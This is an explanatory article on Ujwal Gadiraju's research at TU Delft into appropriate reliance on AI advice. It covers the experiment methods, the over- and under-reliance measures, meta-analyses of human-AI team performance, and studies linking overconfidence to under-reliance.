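# Ujwal Gadiraju's research on appropriate reliance in AI-assisted decisions

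## What is appropriate reliance, and why does Gadiraju aim for it rather than for more trust?

Appropriate reliance means following an AI system's advice when it is right and not following it when it is wrong. The term is used in research on AI-assisted decisions, in which a system recommends an answer and a person makes the final choice. Following wrong advice is called over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is called under-reliance. Ujwal Gadiraju, a computer scientist at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) in the Netherlands, studies why people make both errors and what might help people avoid them.

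Suppose a loan officer has to decide 100 applications with advice from an AI that is right 75% of the time, the accuracy in one of the Delft group's loan experiments. Suppose also that she would decide 60 correctly on her own, and that her mistakes are independent of the AI's. Then both are right on 45 applications, only the AI is right on 30, only the officer is right on 15, and both are wrong on 10. She would get 75 right by accepting every recommendation, losing the 15 that only she had right, and 60 right by rejecting every recommendation, losing the 30 that only the AI had right. If she could tell who was right each time they disagreed, she would get 90.

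More trust in the AI would raise this officer's correct decisions from 60 towards 75, but no further, because the last 15 depend on her overruling the AI when it is wrong. An officer who was a better judge than the AI would make fewer correct decisions if she trusted it more in every case.

Gadiraju's earlier field is crowd computing, which organises large numbers of people online to do small paid tasks, and he recruits participants for most of his reliance experiments in the same way. His TU Delft staff page, *Ujwal Gadiraju*, lists one of his goals as "facilitating better reliance of humans on AI systems", which leaves open whether people should rely on AI more or less.

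Much of the work comes from two doctoral theses at Delft. Gaole He's *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) reports seven chapters of experiments, with 2,304 participants in all, on how people judge their own and the AI's competence, on explanations, and on giving people more control. Salimzadeh's *Living in the Age of AI* (2024) examines how complex and uncertain a decision is, and whether one person or a group makes it. Stefan Buijsman, a philosopher, worked with He on whether people understand what a figure such as "75% accurate" means, and whether analogies make it clearer. Alexander Erlei, an economist at the University of Göttingen, brought a benchmark from his field, used in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), which compares people's changing beliefs about an AI with Bayes' rule, the formula for how far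 evidence should shift a belief.

### Two standards in one definition

The group's 2023 papers define appropriate reliance in two parts. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, write that people should rely on an AI system that is accurate or, more precisely, "more accurate than humans". People should not rely on an inaccurate system or, ideally, on any system "whenever it is wrong". These conditions can conflict, because a system that is more accurate than a person overall can still be wrong in a particular case.

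Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) calls the two standards outcome-graded and strategy-graded reliance. Under the outcome-graded standard, reliance is appropriate if the person followed advice that turned out right and rejected advice that turned out wrong. Nobody can apply that standard at the moment of decision. A loan officer finds out years later whether a borrower repaid, and she may never learn whether the applicants she turned away would have. She can act on the strategy-graded standard, under which relying on the AI is appropriate if, given what she could know at the time, it was more likely to be right than she was.

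A loan officer might follow the AI's advice on a self-employed applicant because she knows it judges such applicants better than she does. If the borrower defaults, a measure based on outcomes counts her decision as over-reliance, even though her strategy was sound. If another officer rejects wrong advice on a whim, the same measure counts that as appropriate reliance.

The 100 applications show how much the standards can differ. The officer and the AI disagree on 45 of them, and the AI is right on 30 of those. If she can't tell these disagreements apart, her best strategy is to accept the advice every time. She then gets 75 right, but gets wrong all 15 applications on which she was right and the AI was wrong. To do better, she needs some sign that varies from case to case, such as how sure she is, how sure the AI is, or an explanation she can check. Much of the research on appropriate reliance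 is a search for such signs.

Fok and Weld argue for the strategy-graded standard, or for dropping the term and judging the performance of the human-AI team. In their example, two people classify images into 1,000 classes. Both can tell perfectly when the AI is right, so both have near-perfect outcome-graded reliance. Yet one team's expected accuracy is 82% and the other's is 55%, and the gap can only come from what each person does after rejecting a wrong answer. With 1,000 classes, it is easy to replace one wrong answer with another. Their objection to outcome grading is weaker for a loan decision, which has two options, so rejecting the wrong one leaves the right one.

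The Delft experiments mostly judge reliance by outcomes, since the experimenters know the correct answers. A finding of over-reliance in these experiments shows that people followed wrong advice. Showing that they had reason to know better takes a further argument. The wider field has not agreed on what makes reliance appropriate either. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experimental papers and found three competing views.

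### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

He defines trust as a subjective attitude, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire, and reliance as objective behaviour, such as adopting the AI's advice. Trust can influence reliance, since people who trust a system may follow it blindly and people who distrust it may avoid it altogether. But observing one is not enough to infer the other. People may rely on an AI without trusting it because they think it is more capable than they are in a particular context, even if they think it is poor in general. They may also do so because they would rather not be responsible for the decision, for example when they face a moral dilemma.

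People who trust an AI equally can also rely on it differently. Biswas and colleagues describe a classic view in HCI (human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers) that people weigh their trust in a machine against their confidence in themselves, and hand over the decision when their trust is greater. On that view, two loan officers with the same trust in the AI will behave differently if one of them is more confident in her own judgement. Raees and Papangelis add the case of a person who trusts a system highly because it tends to agree with them, but has never examined its advice. A high score on a trust questionnaire is not evidence that this person would notice an error.

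A higher trust score is therefore a poor target for a designer. It may not change behaviour, or it may lead people to accept wrong advice along with right advice. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of work on explanations in AI-assisted decisions, reports that earlier research often aimed to maximise how much advice people follow. It also cites a warning against interpreting that amount without a benchmark for how much reliance would be best. If a new interface raises acceptance of the AI's advice from 60% to 80%, decisions may get better or worse depending on which advice people newly accept.

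Gadiraju and his colleagues still measure trust in most experiments, as a possible cause of reliance. Calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how well the system performs, is also among the aims of good collaboration named in He's thesis.

### From automation to AI advice

The concern that people rely too much or too little on machines is older than the AI systems Gadiraju studies. It comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and particularly from work on cockpits and control rooms. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley gave the two failures their usual names: misuse, when people depend on automation they should have checked or overridden, and disuse, when they neglect automation that would have helped them. John Lee and Katrina See proposed a remedy in *Trust in Automation: Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2004). They treated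 trust as an attitude that guides reliance, and argued that designers should help people match their trust to what the automation can do rather than raise it as high as possible.

Psychologists studying forecasts and advice reported findings that at first seemed to conflict. As He and colleagues recount, Berkeley Dietvorst and his co-authors found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. This tendency, called algorithm aversion, can lead people to reject an imperfect algorithm that is still better than they are. Jennifer Logg and her co-authors found the opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation, in participants who gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from a person. Later studies suggest that the direction depends on circumstances. People seem more willing to take an algorithm's advice on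 tasks they regard as objective, and experts discount it more than laypeople do. If people lean both ways, encouraging more trust would help those who rely on algorithms too little but worsen the over-reliance of those who already trust them too much.

Research on AI advice adopted the problem and much of the vocabulary. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021) surveyed the study designs in more than 100 papers and called for common frameworks so that researchers could build on each other's results. Trust calibration became a standard aim, and researchers tried to achieve it by showing people the AI's overall accuracy, its confidence in each answer, or an explanation of how it reached that answer.

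Another group at Delft, Siddharth Mehrotra and his supervisors Catholijn Jonker and Myrthe Tielman, studies appropriate trust rather than appropriate reliance. In *Designing for Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), Mehrotra treats trust as a belief about how trustworthy a system is, based on its ability, integrity and benevolence. People should neither over-trust a system, which leads to misuse, nor under-trust it, which leads to disuse. He proposes an AI agent whose explanations give people information about its trustworthiness, so that they can adjust their trust. In *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023), Mehrotra, Jonker, Tielman and their co-authors sort related concepts by whether they concern beliefs, intentions or actions.

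Appropriate trust, as Mehrotra uses the term, is a belief, whereas Gadiraju's appropriate reliance is an action. A loan officer can correctly believe that her AI adviser is right three times in four and still follow it on every application where it is wrong. But beliefs about a system's integrity or benevolence cover things that a count of right and wrong decisions leaves out, such as whether a policing system serves the values of its users. The two approaches are compatible, and researchers would measure different things under each.

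### Complementary team performance

Gadiraju wants appropriate reliance to produce complementary team performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. When the person has the final say, the team's number of correct answers equals the AI's, minus the cases where the person overruled right advice, plus the cases where the person replaced wrong advice with the right answer. The team therefore beats the AI only if the person corrects more of the AI's answers than they spoil. Even perfect reliance cannot produce a gain if the person knows nothing that the AI does not. If the loan officer's 60 correct decisions had all been among the AI's 75, the team could have got at most 75 right.

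Such teams are uncommon. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in standard deviations, using Hedges' g. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). This loss was slightly larger (g = −0.27) in tasks where people chose among fixed options, the kind Gadiraju mostly studies.

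The average combines two opposite results. People and AI together did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a set of experiments that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI on different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%, so people spoiled four more answers than they repaired in every 100. In classifying images of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people managed 81% and the two together 90%, so people repaired 17 more answers than they spoiled in every 100. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to believe the AI, a hypothesis that their data suggest but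 do not test.

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. So where the AI alone would have done better, people must have overruled it in the wrong places. Research on appropriate reliance tries to correct this failure. The experiments may also have made it hard for people to do well. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of the same 74 papers, found that most of the studies lacked features that help people learn, such as telling them whether their answers were correct. Without that feedback, people have little chance of learning when to doubt the AI. Team results were somewhat better in studies that provided it, though the difference was tentative.

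Newer AI has not changed the pattern so far. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents search for and code studies of generative AI. By October 2026 the collection held 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure deserves more caution, because only 171 of the results included a measurement of the AI alone, and the human checks on the agents' work were small.

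Vaccaro and colleagues accept that law, ethics or safety can require keeping a person involved even when the AI alone does better, and in such settings an improvement over the unaided person is worth having. Gadiraju and Balayn (2025), in *The Enterprising and Elusive Prospects of Human-AI Collaboration*, ask organisations to design AI that augments people rather than replacing them, and to judge the result by the values of those affected as well as by performance. This is partly a view about what work should be like, which a meta-analysis of accuracy could not settle.

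Gadiraju has publicly described the goal as one that may never be reached for good. His March 2023 talk at Delft, *The How, What, and Why of Effective Human-AI Decision Making* (Gadiraju, 2023), was subtitled "or How I Discovered this Sisyphean Task", after the king in Greek myth who must roll a boulder uphill forever. He used "Sisyphean" again, with a question mark, in a talk at Microsoft Research, *Effective Human-AI Decision-Making or Everyone* (Gadiraju). The abstract of the Delft talk calls appropriate reliance a "non-trivial objective" for two reasons. People find it hard to judge whether to believe a single piece of advice, especially when they get no feedback on how the AI performs. And an accuracy figure from one dataset may not hold for cases unlike the AI's training data, so a loan officer who knows how often the AI was right about last year's applicants may still not know how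 often it will be right about this year's.

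## How do the experiments measure over-reliance and under-reliance?

If a loan officer approves an application that an AI also recommends approving, her final answer does not show whether she followed the advice or would have approved the loan anyway. So when a task involves a single choice, participants in He's experiments first answer alone, then see the AI's advice on the same case and give a final answer. When the advice contradicts the first answer, the final answer shows which of the two the participant preferred.

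*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) traces the procedure to psychological research on advice between people. In that research, a "judge" makes a decision, hears from an advisor and may then revise the decision. The procedure has since become standard in research on AI advice, and Raees and Papangelis found it in 20 of the 22 experimental papers they reviewed.

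### A loan experiment from start to finish

The loan experiment by He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, on stated accuracy and analogies, followed the usual order of work. They preregistered their hypotheses, recording them before collecting any data so that nobody could later adjust them to fit the results.

The researchers chose ten loan applications from a public dataset, each with twelve features such as income, credit history and loan amount. They trained a simple statistical model on the dataset and used its confidence to select a mix of easy and hard cases. The AI's advice was right on seven of the ten, which the researchers treated as consistent with the 75% accuracy they announced to participants. They avoided announcing 90% or 95% because participants could then have accepted every recommendation with little risk.

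In a pilot study, 20 people decided the same applications without advice. They got 43% right on average, 68% on the cases the researchers had rated easy and 20% on the hard ones, so there was plenty of room for an AI to help. Pilots are standard in crowdsourcing, Gadiraju's earlier field. *The State of Pilot Study Reporting in Crowdsourcing*, which TU Delft lists among his publications, argues that researchers often mention their pilots only in passing, and that the missing details make studies harder to replicate. He's thesis gives this pilot's size, pay, procedure and results.

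The researchers then calculated that they needed 273 participants to have a 90% chance of detecting a moderate difference between three groups. They recruited 316 through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Participants had to be adults with good English and an approval rate of at least 90% on the site. They earned £1.50 for an estimated 12 minutes, plus 10p for each correct decision, so that following bad advice would reduce their pay.

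Participants who earn a fixed fee have a reason to hurry, and one who clicks through without reading can look like one who trusts the AI blindly. The researchers therefore spread five attention checks through the loan study. They excluded two people who failed a check and 33 who finished in under seven minutes, which left 281. In the logical reasoning study by He and colleagues, the reading passage in one check contained a hidden instruction to select answer B. The submit button also stayed locked for 30 seconds on each task. Even so, 65 of the 314 participants failed at least one check.

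Each participant in the loan study was randomly assigned to one of three groups. The first saw only the AI's recommendation. The second was also told that the system was 75% accurate, and the third was given both the accuracy figure and an analogy for it, such as a comparison with the five-day weather forecast. Before the task, participants rated how comfortable they were with numbers and with technology. Afterwards they filled in the Trust in Automation questionnaire, which includes questions about the system's reliability and its developers' intentions.

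Participants' answers about their trust in automation predicted their behaviour only weakly. Those who said they generally trusted automation more switched to correct advice more often (a correlation of 0.27), but they also gave up their own correct answers more often (0.18). Other groups report similar results. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's descriptions of their own reliance had a correlation of 0.43 with how often they agreed with the AI, which accounts for about 18% of the variation in agreement.

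The researchers compared the groups with the Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks participants' scores and so does not require them to follow a bell curve. Where the groups differed, the researchers compared them in pairs with Mann-Whitney tests. Testing more hypotheses makes it more likely that one will appear to succeed by chance, so the researchers divided the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by four, the number of hypotheses.

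The 2,304 participants in He's thesis received around £15,000 in total for about 1,500 hours of their time. Recruiting that many practising loan officers would be hard.

### Five measures of the same ten decisions

Suppose a person makes ten yes/no decisions. Before any advice, the person and the AI are both right on three and both wrong on one. Only the AI is right on four, and only the person is right on two. The AI alone would score 7 and the person alone 5. If the person sided with whoever was right in all six disagreements, the score would be 9.

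User A switches to the AI's answer on three of the four tasks where only the AI is right, and keeps her own answer on one of the two where only she is right. User B accepts all of the AI's advice. Both score 7, the same as the AI alone. The table gives their results on the five measures that Gaole He uses.

| Measure | Formula | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the AI's ÷ all final answers | 8/10 | 10/10 |
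| Switch fraction | Switches to the AI's answer ÷ initial disagreements | 4/6 | 6/6 |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | Right final answers after a disagreement ÷ initial disagreements | 4/6 | 4/6 |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Switches to right advice ÷ tasks where the person was first wrong and the AI right | 3/4 | 4/4 |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | Right first answers kept ÷ tasks where the person was first right and the AI wrong | 1/2 | 0/2 |

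Accuracy does not distinguish the two users, over all ten tasks or over the six disagreements. The agreement and switch fractions show that B followed more advice, but not whether he was right to. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, give the example of an AI that is right on seven of ten yes/no tasks and a person who follows seven of its recommendations. The person can get anywhere from four to ten tasks right, depending on which seven they follow.

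Schemmer and colleagues introduced two measures: RAIR, where a low value indicates under-reliance, and RSR, where a low value indicates over-reliance. User A made one error of each kind, while both of User B's errors in the disagreements were over-reliance.

The two measures also show when a person will correct more of the AI's answers than they spoil, which is what a team needs to beat its AI. Let *a* be the number of tasks where only the AI is right and *h* the number where only the person is right. If people keep their answers whenever the AI agrees with them, the team does better than the AI alone when

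RSR × *h* > (1 − RAIR) × *a*.

The left side counts the corrected answers and the right side counts the spoiled ones. For User A both sides equal 1, so she scores the same as the AI. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the team beats both the person and the AI. Users A and B both fail this test. The test gets harder to pass as the AI improves. If there were six tasks that only the AI got right and one that only the person got right, rejecting correct advice once would cancel the one correction the person could make.

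Neither measure means much without the other. Someone who rarely changes an answer, for example, will have a high RSR even if they can't tell good advice from bad. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Those who saw the AI's advice without explanations had a RAIR of 30% and an RSR of 72%, so they gave in to wrong advice 28% of the time, almost as often as they accepted right advice. Schemmer and colleagues nevertheless took the high RSR as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice. Participants who also saw which words had influenced the AI accepted right advice 39% of the time and wrong advice 31% of the time. This gap was wider, though the rise in RAIR was only borderline significant (p = 0.05).

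*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) adapts the two-stage method to advice from language models. It combines the measures into a ratio, the rate of following right advice divided by the rate of following wrong advice. User A scores 1.5 and User B scores 1, as would anyone who can't tell right advice from wrong. The hotel review groups score about 1.05 without explanations and 1.27 with them. The ratio is convenient, but it is undefined for a person who never follows wrong advice, so it can't show whether that person also ignored right advice.

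### What the measures leave out

RSR depends on tasks where the person's first answer was right and the AI was wrong, and an experiment may contain very few of them. In the logical reasoning study, the AI was wrong on two of the six tasks in each batch. A participant who first got one of those two right could only have an RSR of 0 or 1 for that batch, and a participant who got neither right had no RSR. Averaging over hundreds of people makes the estimate steadier, but researchers must decide whether to leave out the people without an RSR or assign them a value, and that choice can shift the average.

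A more accurate AI makes this problem worse. If the AI is right 95% of the time, a participant will see about one wrong recommendation in 20 tasks, and may have got that task wrong even without the AI. Researchers can include more wrong advice, as Schemmer and colleagues did. Their AI was right on 86% of reviews in general, but they picked 16 reviews so that it was wrong on half, which gave each participant up to eight chances to resist wrong advice. However, the AI was no better than chance on these reviews, and participants who noticed had good reason to trust it less than they would in ordinary use.

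RAIR and RSR also exclude every task on which the person and the AI first agree. In what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, researchers count all the tasks and treat any wrong final answer after wrong advice as over-reliance. In the example, User A gives the same wrong answer as the AI on two of the three tasks the AI gets wrong, so her over-reliance is two thirds on the traditional view. It is half on the newer view, which RAIR and RSR follow, because RSR leaves out the task that both got wrong from the start. Her under-reliance is one in seven on the traditional view and one in four on the newer one. Ten of the 22 papers use the traditional view and ten use the newer one, so their figures for over-reliance are not directly comparable. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) still takes the older approach, dividing its results by whether the AI was right or wrong.

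Schemmer and colleagues exclude agreement because it doesn't show whom the person relied on. They also see an ethical difference between an AI that leads someone to abandon a right answer and one that repeats a mistake the person had already made. That is a good reason to distinguish the two cases, but the second still matters. A bank loses money on a bad loan either way, and a loan officer who might have reconsidered her answer may not do so once the AI agrees with her. In He's loan experiment, only 0.5% of participants ever changed an answer that the AI had confirmed. RAIR and RSR can't show whether any of the others would have reconsidered without the confirmation.

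Both measures also depend on outcomes, so User B gets an RSR of 0 even if he could not tell good advice from bad and accepting all of it was his best policy. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) instead compare people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information and follows whichever party is more likely to be right in each case. They divide a person's shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

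If the information on the screen were enough to work out who was right each time, the rational decision-maker would follow the AI in four of the six disagreements and score 9. User A also followed it in four, so the two points she lost are entirely discrimination loss. User B followed it in all six, which limits the score to 7, so his two lost points are entirely reliance loss. A would need help telling good advice from bad, whereas B would first have to stop accepting everything. Separating the two losses is more useful to a designer than counting errors, but it requires an estimate of how likely the AI and the person were to be right in each case. Guo and colleagues applied the method to three well-known experiments and in each found sources of loss that the original interpretation had not accounted for.

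All of these comparisons with a person's unaided judgement need a first answer, given before the person sees the AI's advice, and asking for one may change how people treat that advice. Some researchers have proposed it as a remedy for over-reliance because it makes people think before they see the advice. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, tested this with 300 people who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. Half gave a first answer, and half saw the advice immediately. The AI was wrong on four of the 15 cases. Asking for a first answer increased over-reliance in this task. An earlier experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues had found less over-reliance with a first answer than with immediate advice and an explanation, so the direction of the effect may depend on the task.

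Schoeffer and colleagues raise two concerns. People may be reluctant to abandon their first answer, and in many real decisions nobody records an independent answer before seeing the AI's recommendation. A loan officer whose software opens each file with a risk score, for example, never gives a first answer of her own. Over-reliance measured in a two-stage experiment is therefore a poor guide to over-reliance in her office. Comparisons between groups in the same experiment are safer because everyone follows the same procedure, but they may not hold in real decisions either. Spillner and colleagues found that explanations raised trust only when people had given a first answer.

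### Crowd workers and real decisions

In 20 of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were laypeople or crowd workers. Nearly half of the papers used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise, and seven simulated the AI. In He's loan experiment, a participant who wrongly approved an application lost a 10p bonus. If a loan officer makes the same mistake, her employer may hold her responsible, and if she wrongly refuses an application, a family may lose its home.

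Low stakes could make crowd experiments either overstate or understate over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis cite evidence that people over-rely less when a right answer is worth the effort of checking, which suggests that the experiments overstate it. But a loan officer with a long queue of applications may have less time to check each one than a participant who has only ten.

Participants' lack of expertise is a problem for these measures. The 20 people in the loan pilot did worse than chance, partly because the researchers had included hard cases. When people know little about a task, many of their correct first answers are lucky guesses. Sticking to such a guess against wrong advice raises their RSR, whereas an experienced loan officer who rejects wrong advice may have noticed something in the file.

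Crowd workers are reasonable participants for studying how laypeople use AI advice, the main concern of He's thesis. Random assignment also lets researchers attribute a difference between groups to the design they changed. These experiments are therefore better suited to testing whether a design changes behaviour than to predicting how often a bank's staff will accept wrong advice.

Criticism of this setting has grown. In *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?*, a review for CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, Raees, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that the field largely neglects to reproduce realistic decisions. *Unpacking Trust Dynamics in the LLM Supply Chain*, which TU Delft lists among Gadiraju's publications, similarly objects that empirical research on trust in AI has stayed in the laboratory and concentrated on end users and the systems they use. It looks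 instead at the organisations that produce and use large language models, the technology behind chatbots. In a bank, for example, whether an officer follows the AI may depend on what her manager expects and whether the bank trusts the AI's supplier, neither of which a participant on Prolific has to consider.

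## Why do people rely on AI too little or too much?

Whether a loan officer should follow an AI that is right 75% of the time depends on how often she is right herself, so she can go wrong by misjudging either the AI or herself. In his thesis, He concludes that misjudging the AI's competence can cause over-reliance and that misjudging one's own can cause under-reliance. The experiments clearly show that people make both misjudgements, but provide weaker evidence of their effects.

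### Stating the AI's accuracy

The loan experiment by He, Buijsman and Gadiraju tested whether telling people how accurate an AI is would help them judge it better. The experiment had 281 participants in three groups. Two groups read that the AI was 75% accurate, and one of those also read an analogy for that figure. The researchers thought that people who are uncomfortable with percentages might not know how to use the figure, and that a comparison with something familiar, such as a weather forecast, might help.

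Neither the figure nor the analogy produced appropriate reliance, possibly because people differ in how much they trust weather forecasts, so the same analogy could reassure one participant and warn another. The researchers therefore showed each participant analogies from several domains in a follow-up with 248 people, but these did not help either. The first experiment was only large enough to detect a moderate difference between the groups, so it could have missed a small benefit.

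Participants under-relied on the AI, even though it was far more accurate than people in the pilot who worked without advice. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju suspected that participants overrated their own ability. This would explain why the accuracy figure made no difference, since people who think they are right on eight applications in ten have little reason to defer to an AI that is right on seven or eight. But the researchers inferred this explanation from the null results and had not tested it.

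### People who overrate themselves

Gadiraju and his colleagues tested this in the logical reasoning study. They started from the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people who are poor at a task to overestimate how well they do it. Justin Kruger and David Dunning, the psychologists who described the effect in 1999, argued that recognising a good answer takes much the same skill as producing one. People who lack the skill therefore make more mistakes and notice fewer of them. The best performers tend to underestimate themselves.

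The 249 participants answered two batches of six multiple-choice questions, each about a short written argument. They received AI advice that was right on four questions in each batch. After each batch, participants estimated how many questions they had got right, and the researchers subtracted the actual score from the estimate.

In the first batch, 101 people overestimated their score. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 32% of the time, compared with 53% for people who estimated their score exactly. When their first answer was wrong and the AI's advice was right, they accepted the advice 27% of the time, compared with 58% for the accurate estimators. This measure is called RAIR. The overestimators got 45% of their final answers right, compared with 61% for the accurate estimators and 72% for the underestimators. The three groups did not differ significantly in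 how much they said they trusted the AI.

To check whether this was the Dunning-Kruger effect, Gadiraju and colleagues compared the 63 lowest scorers with the 63 highest. Of the lowest scorers, 73% had overestimated their score, compared with 11% of the highest. The lowest scorers also agreed with the AI less often (46% of the time, against 75%). They concluded that people who show the effect rely too little on AI, and that this limits their performance.

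The timing of the self-estimates weakens this conclusion. Participants gave them after seeing the AI's advice, and the researchers compared them with final scores, which the advice had affected. Suppose two people each get three of six questions right on their own, and the AI could correct two of each person's mistakes. Both later estimate that they got four right. One accepts the two corrections, scores five and counts as an underestimator. The other rejects them, scores three and counts as an overestimator. Both had the same ability and gave the same estimate, so in this example under-reliance caused the overestimation.

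The comparison of low and high scorers has a similar problem. Anyone who accepted all the advice would have scored four out of six, so anyone who scored lower must have given at least one wrong final answer where the AI was right. The overestimators averaged 2.7. Low scorers would inevitably include many people who had rejected good advice, regardless of how they assessed themselves.

Overestimators seem to have had trouble telling good advice from bad, and were not simply stubborn. If inflated self-confidence were the main cause, they should also have kept their right answers when the AI was wrong. But their average RSR, which measures this, was only 27%, compared with 67% for underestimators. These averages are rough because each batch had only two wrong recommendations.

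Overconfidence may still cause under-reliance. Researchers could test this better by asking people to estimate their score before they see any advice, then comparing the estimate with the score of their first answers.

### The tutorial

Between the two batches, about half of the participants took a tutorial meant to correct their self-assessment. They answered four more questions with AI advice. When their final answer was wrong, they saw the right answer and an explanation of why it was right and theirs was wrong. The other participants answered the same four questions without feedback.

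The researchers then looked at the 87 tutorial takers who had misjudged their first score. Their estimates were off by an average of 1.67 questions before the tutorial and 1.14 after it. Some came to rely on the AI more, and others less.

| | Underestimators (37), before → after | Overestimators (50), before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers correct | 73% → 55% | 46% → 51% |
| RAIR | 68% → 45% | 24% → 36% |
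| RSR | 72% → 30% | 29% → 52% |

All three declines among underestimators were statistically significant. None of the overestimators' gains met the researchers' corrected threshold of 0.0125, though the p-values for RAIR (0.038) and RSR (0.020) were fairly close.

Gadiraju and his colleagues interpret this to mean that the tutorial helped people who had overestimated themselves and harmed those who had underestimated themselves. They suggest that the second group came to think they were better than the AI, or lost confidence in it after seeing its mistakes. The AI was wrong on two of the four tutorial questions, so anyone who judged it by the tutorial would have underrated it. They recommend that future tutorials show the strengths of both the person and the AI as well as their weaknesses.

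The same results could have appeared even if the tutorial had no effect. The researchers sorted people by their results on six questions, where luck matters a great deal. Underestimators had done unusually well in the first batch and overestimators unusually badly, so regression to the mean would tend to move both groups towards the average of 57% in the second, and both did move that way. Regression to the mean could also explain some of the improvement in self-estimates, because the analysis left out everyone whose first estimate was exactly right and whose second could only be as good or worse.

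The before-and-after tests did not include people who misjudged their score but did not take the tutorial, so they cannot show how much of the change was due to chance. When the researchers compared everyone who took the tutorial with everyone who did not, they found no significant difference in second-batch accuracy (p = 0.12) or in any measure of reliance. They suggest that the benefit to one group cancelled the harm to the other, which is possible, but a tutorial with no effect on reliance would give the same result.

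### Overestimation with ChatGPT

Another experiment on logical reasoning seems to contradict the Delft result. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) asked 246 people to solve 20 problems from the American law school admission test and required them to consult ChatGPT-4o at least once for each problem. On average, participants got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5 right. ChatGPT alone got 13.7 right, and 3,543 people who had worked without AI in an earlier study averaged 9.5.

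The participants overestimated their scores, but the researchers reported that the Dunning-Kruger effect had disappeared. They based this on a statistical model in which a person's estimate of their own performance depends on

(θ + *b*) / σ,

where θ is the person's skill, *b* is a bias shared by the whole group and σ is noise, which reflects how little people know about their own skill. If σ is 1, everyone overestimates by the same amount on the model's scale. If σ is above 1, estimates vary less than skill does, so weak performers overestimate the most. The researchers put σ at 1.78 for people without AI and 1.01 for people with it. In a second study, they promised 452 people a bonus for accurate estimates, and about half of them used AI. The figures were then 1.53 and 1.13.

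The pattern was weaker in the raw scores but still there. The lowest-scoring group in the first study got 10.8 right and estimated 15.3, a gap of 4.5. The highest-scoring group got 16 right and estimated 17.7, a gap of 1.7. In the second study, the difference in overestimation between the bottom and top groups was 0.73 standard deviations with AI and 1.42 without it.

The two experiments therefore do not conflict directly. In the raw scores, both teams found that low performers overestimated themselves more. The effect disappeared only when Fernandes and colleagues used their model to separate a general bias from poor self-knowledge, which He and colleagues did not attempt. Participants also used AI differently. Those at Delft had already answered alone and could ignore the advice, while 145 of the 246 ChatGPT users described relying on it heavily, for instance by pasting in the question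 and accepting the answer. When most people submit ChatGPT's answers, their scores differ less, and so do the errors in their estimates.

Participants' heavy reliance on ChatGPT suggests that they may also have overestimated their joint score because they overestimated the AI. After the task, they guessed that ChatGPT alone would have got 17.7 problems right, four more than it did. The study by He and colleagues also asked about a joint score, so its measure can't separate people who overrate themselves, and would tend to under-rely, from people who overrate the AI, and would tend to over-rely.

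Koch (2026) discusses both experiments in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* and argues that AI can lead to either error, depending on where people get their confidence. Knowledge of a subject can help people judge their own work accurately, while fluent AI answers can make them feel more capable than they are. The proposal is reasonable, but Koch offers no new data. Koch also claims that AI widens the gap between how well people do and how well they think they did. The second ChatGPT study does not support this, since people overestimated their scores by 3.8 problems with AI and 3.9 without it.

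Participants' confidence in an answer was also a weak guide to whether it was right. Among ChatGPT users in the first study, confidence averaged 82 out of 100 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones, so a person who checked only the answers she felt unsure about would miss many mistakes. Participants who reported more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores slightly more (a correlation of about 0.2 in both studies).

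### Complex and uncertain tasks

The same person may rely on AI too little in one task and too much in another. *A Missing Piece in the Puzzle* (Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju, 2023) surveyed earlier experiments and found that researchers had paid little attention to how complex their tasks were. This makes it hard to know whether a result from one task applies to another.

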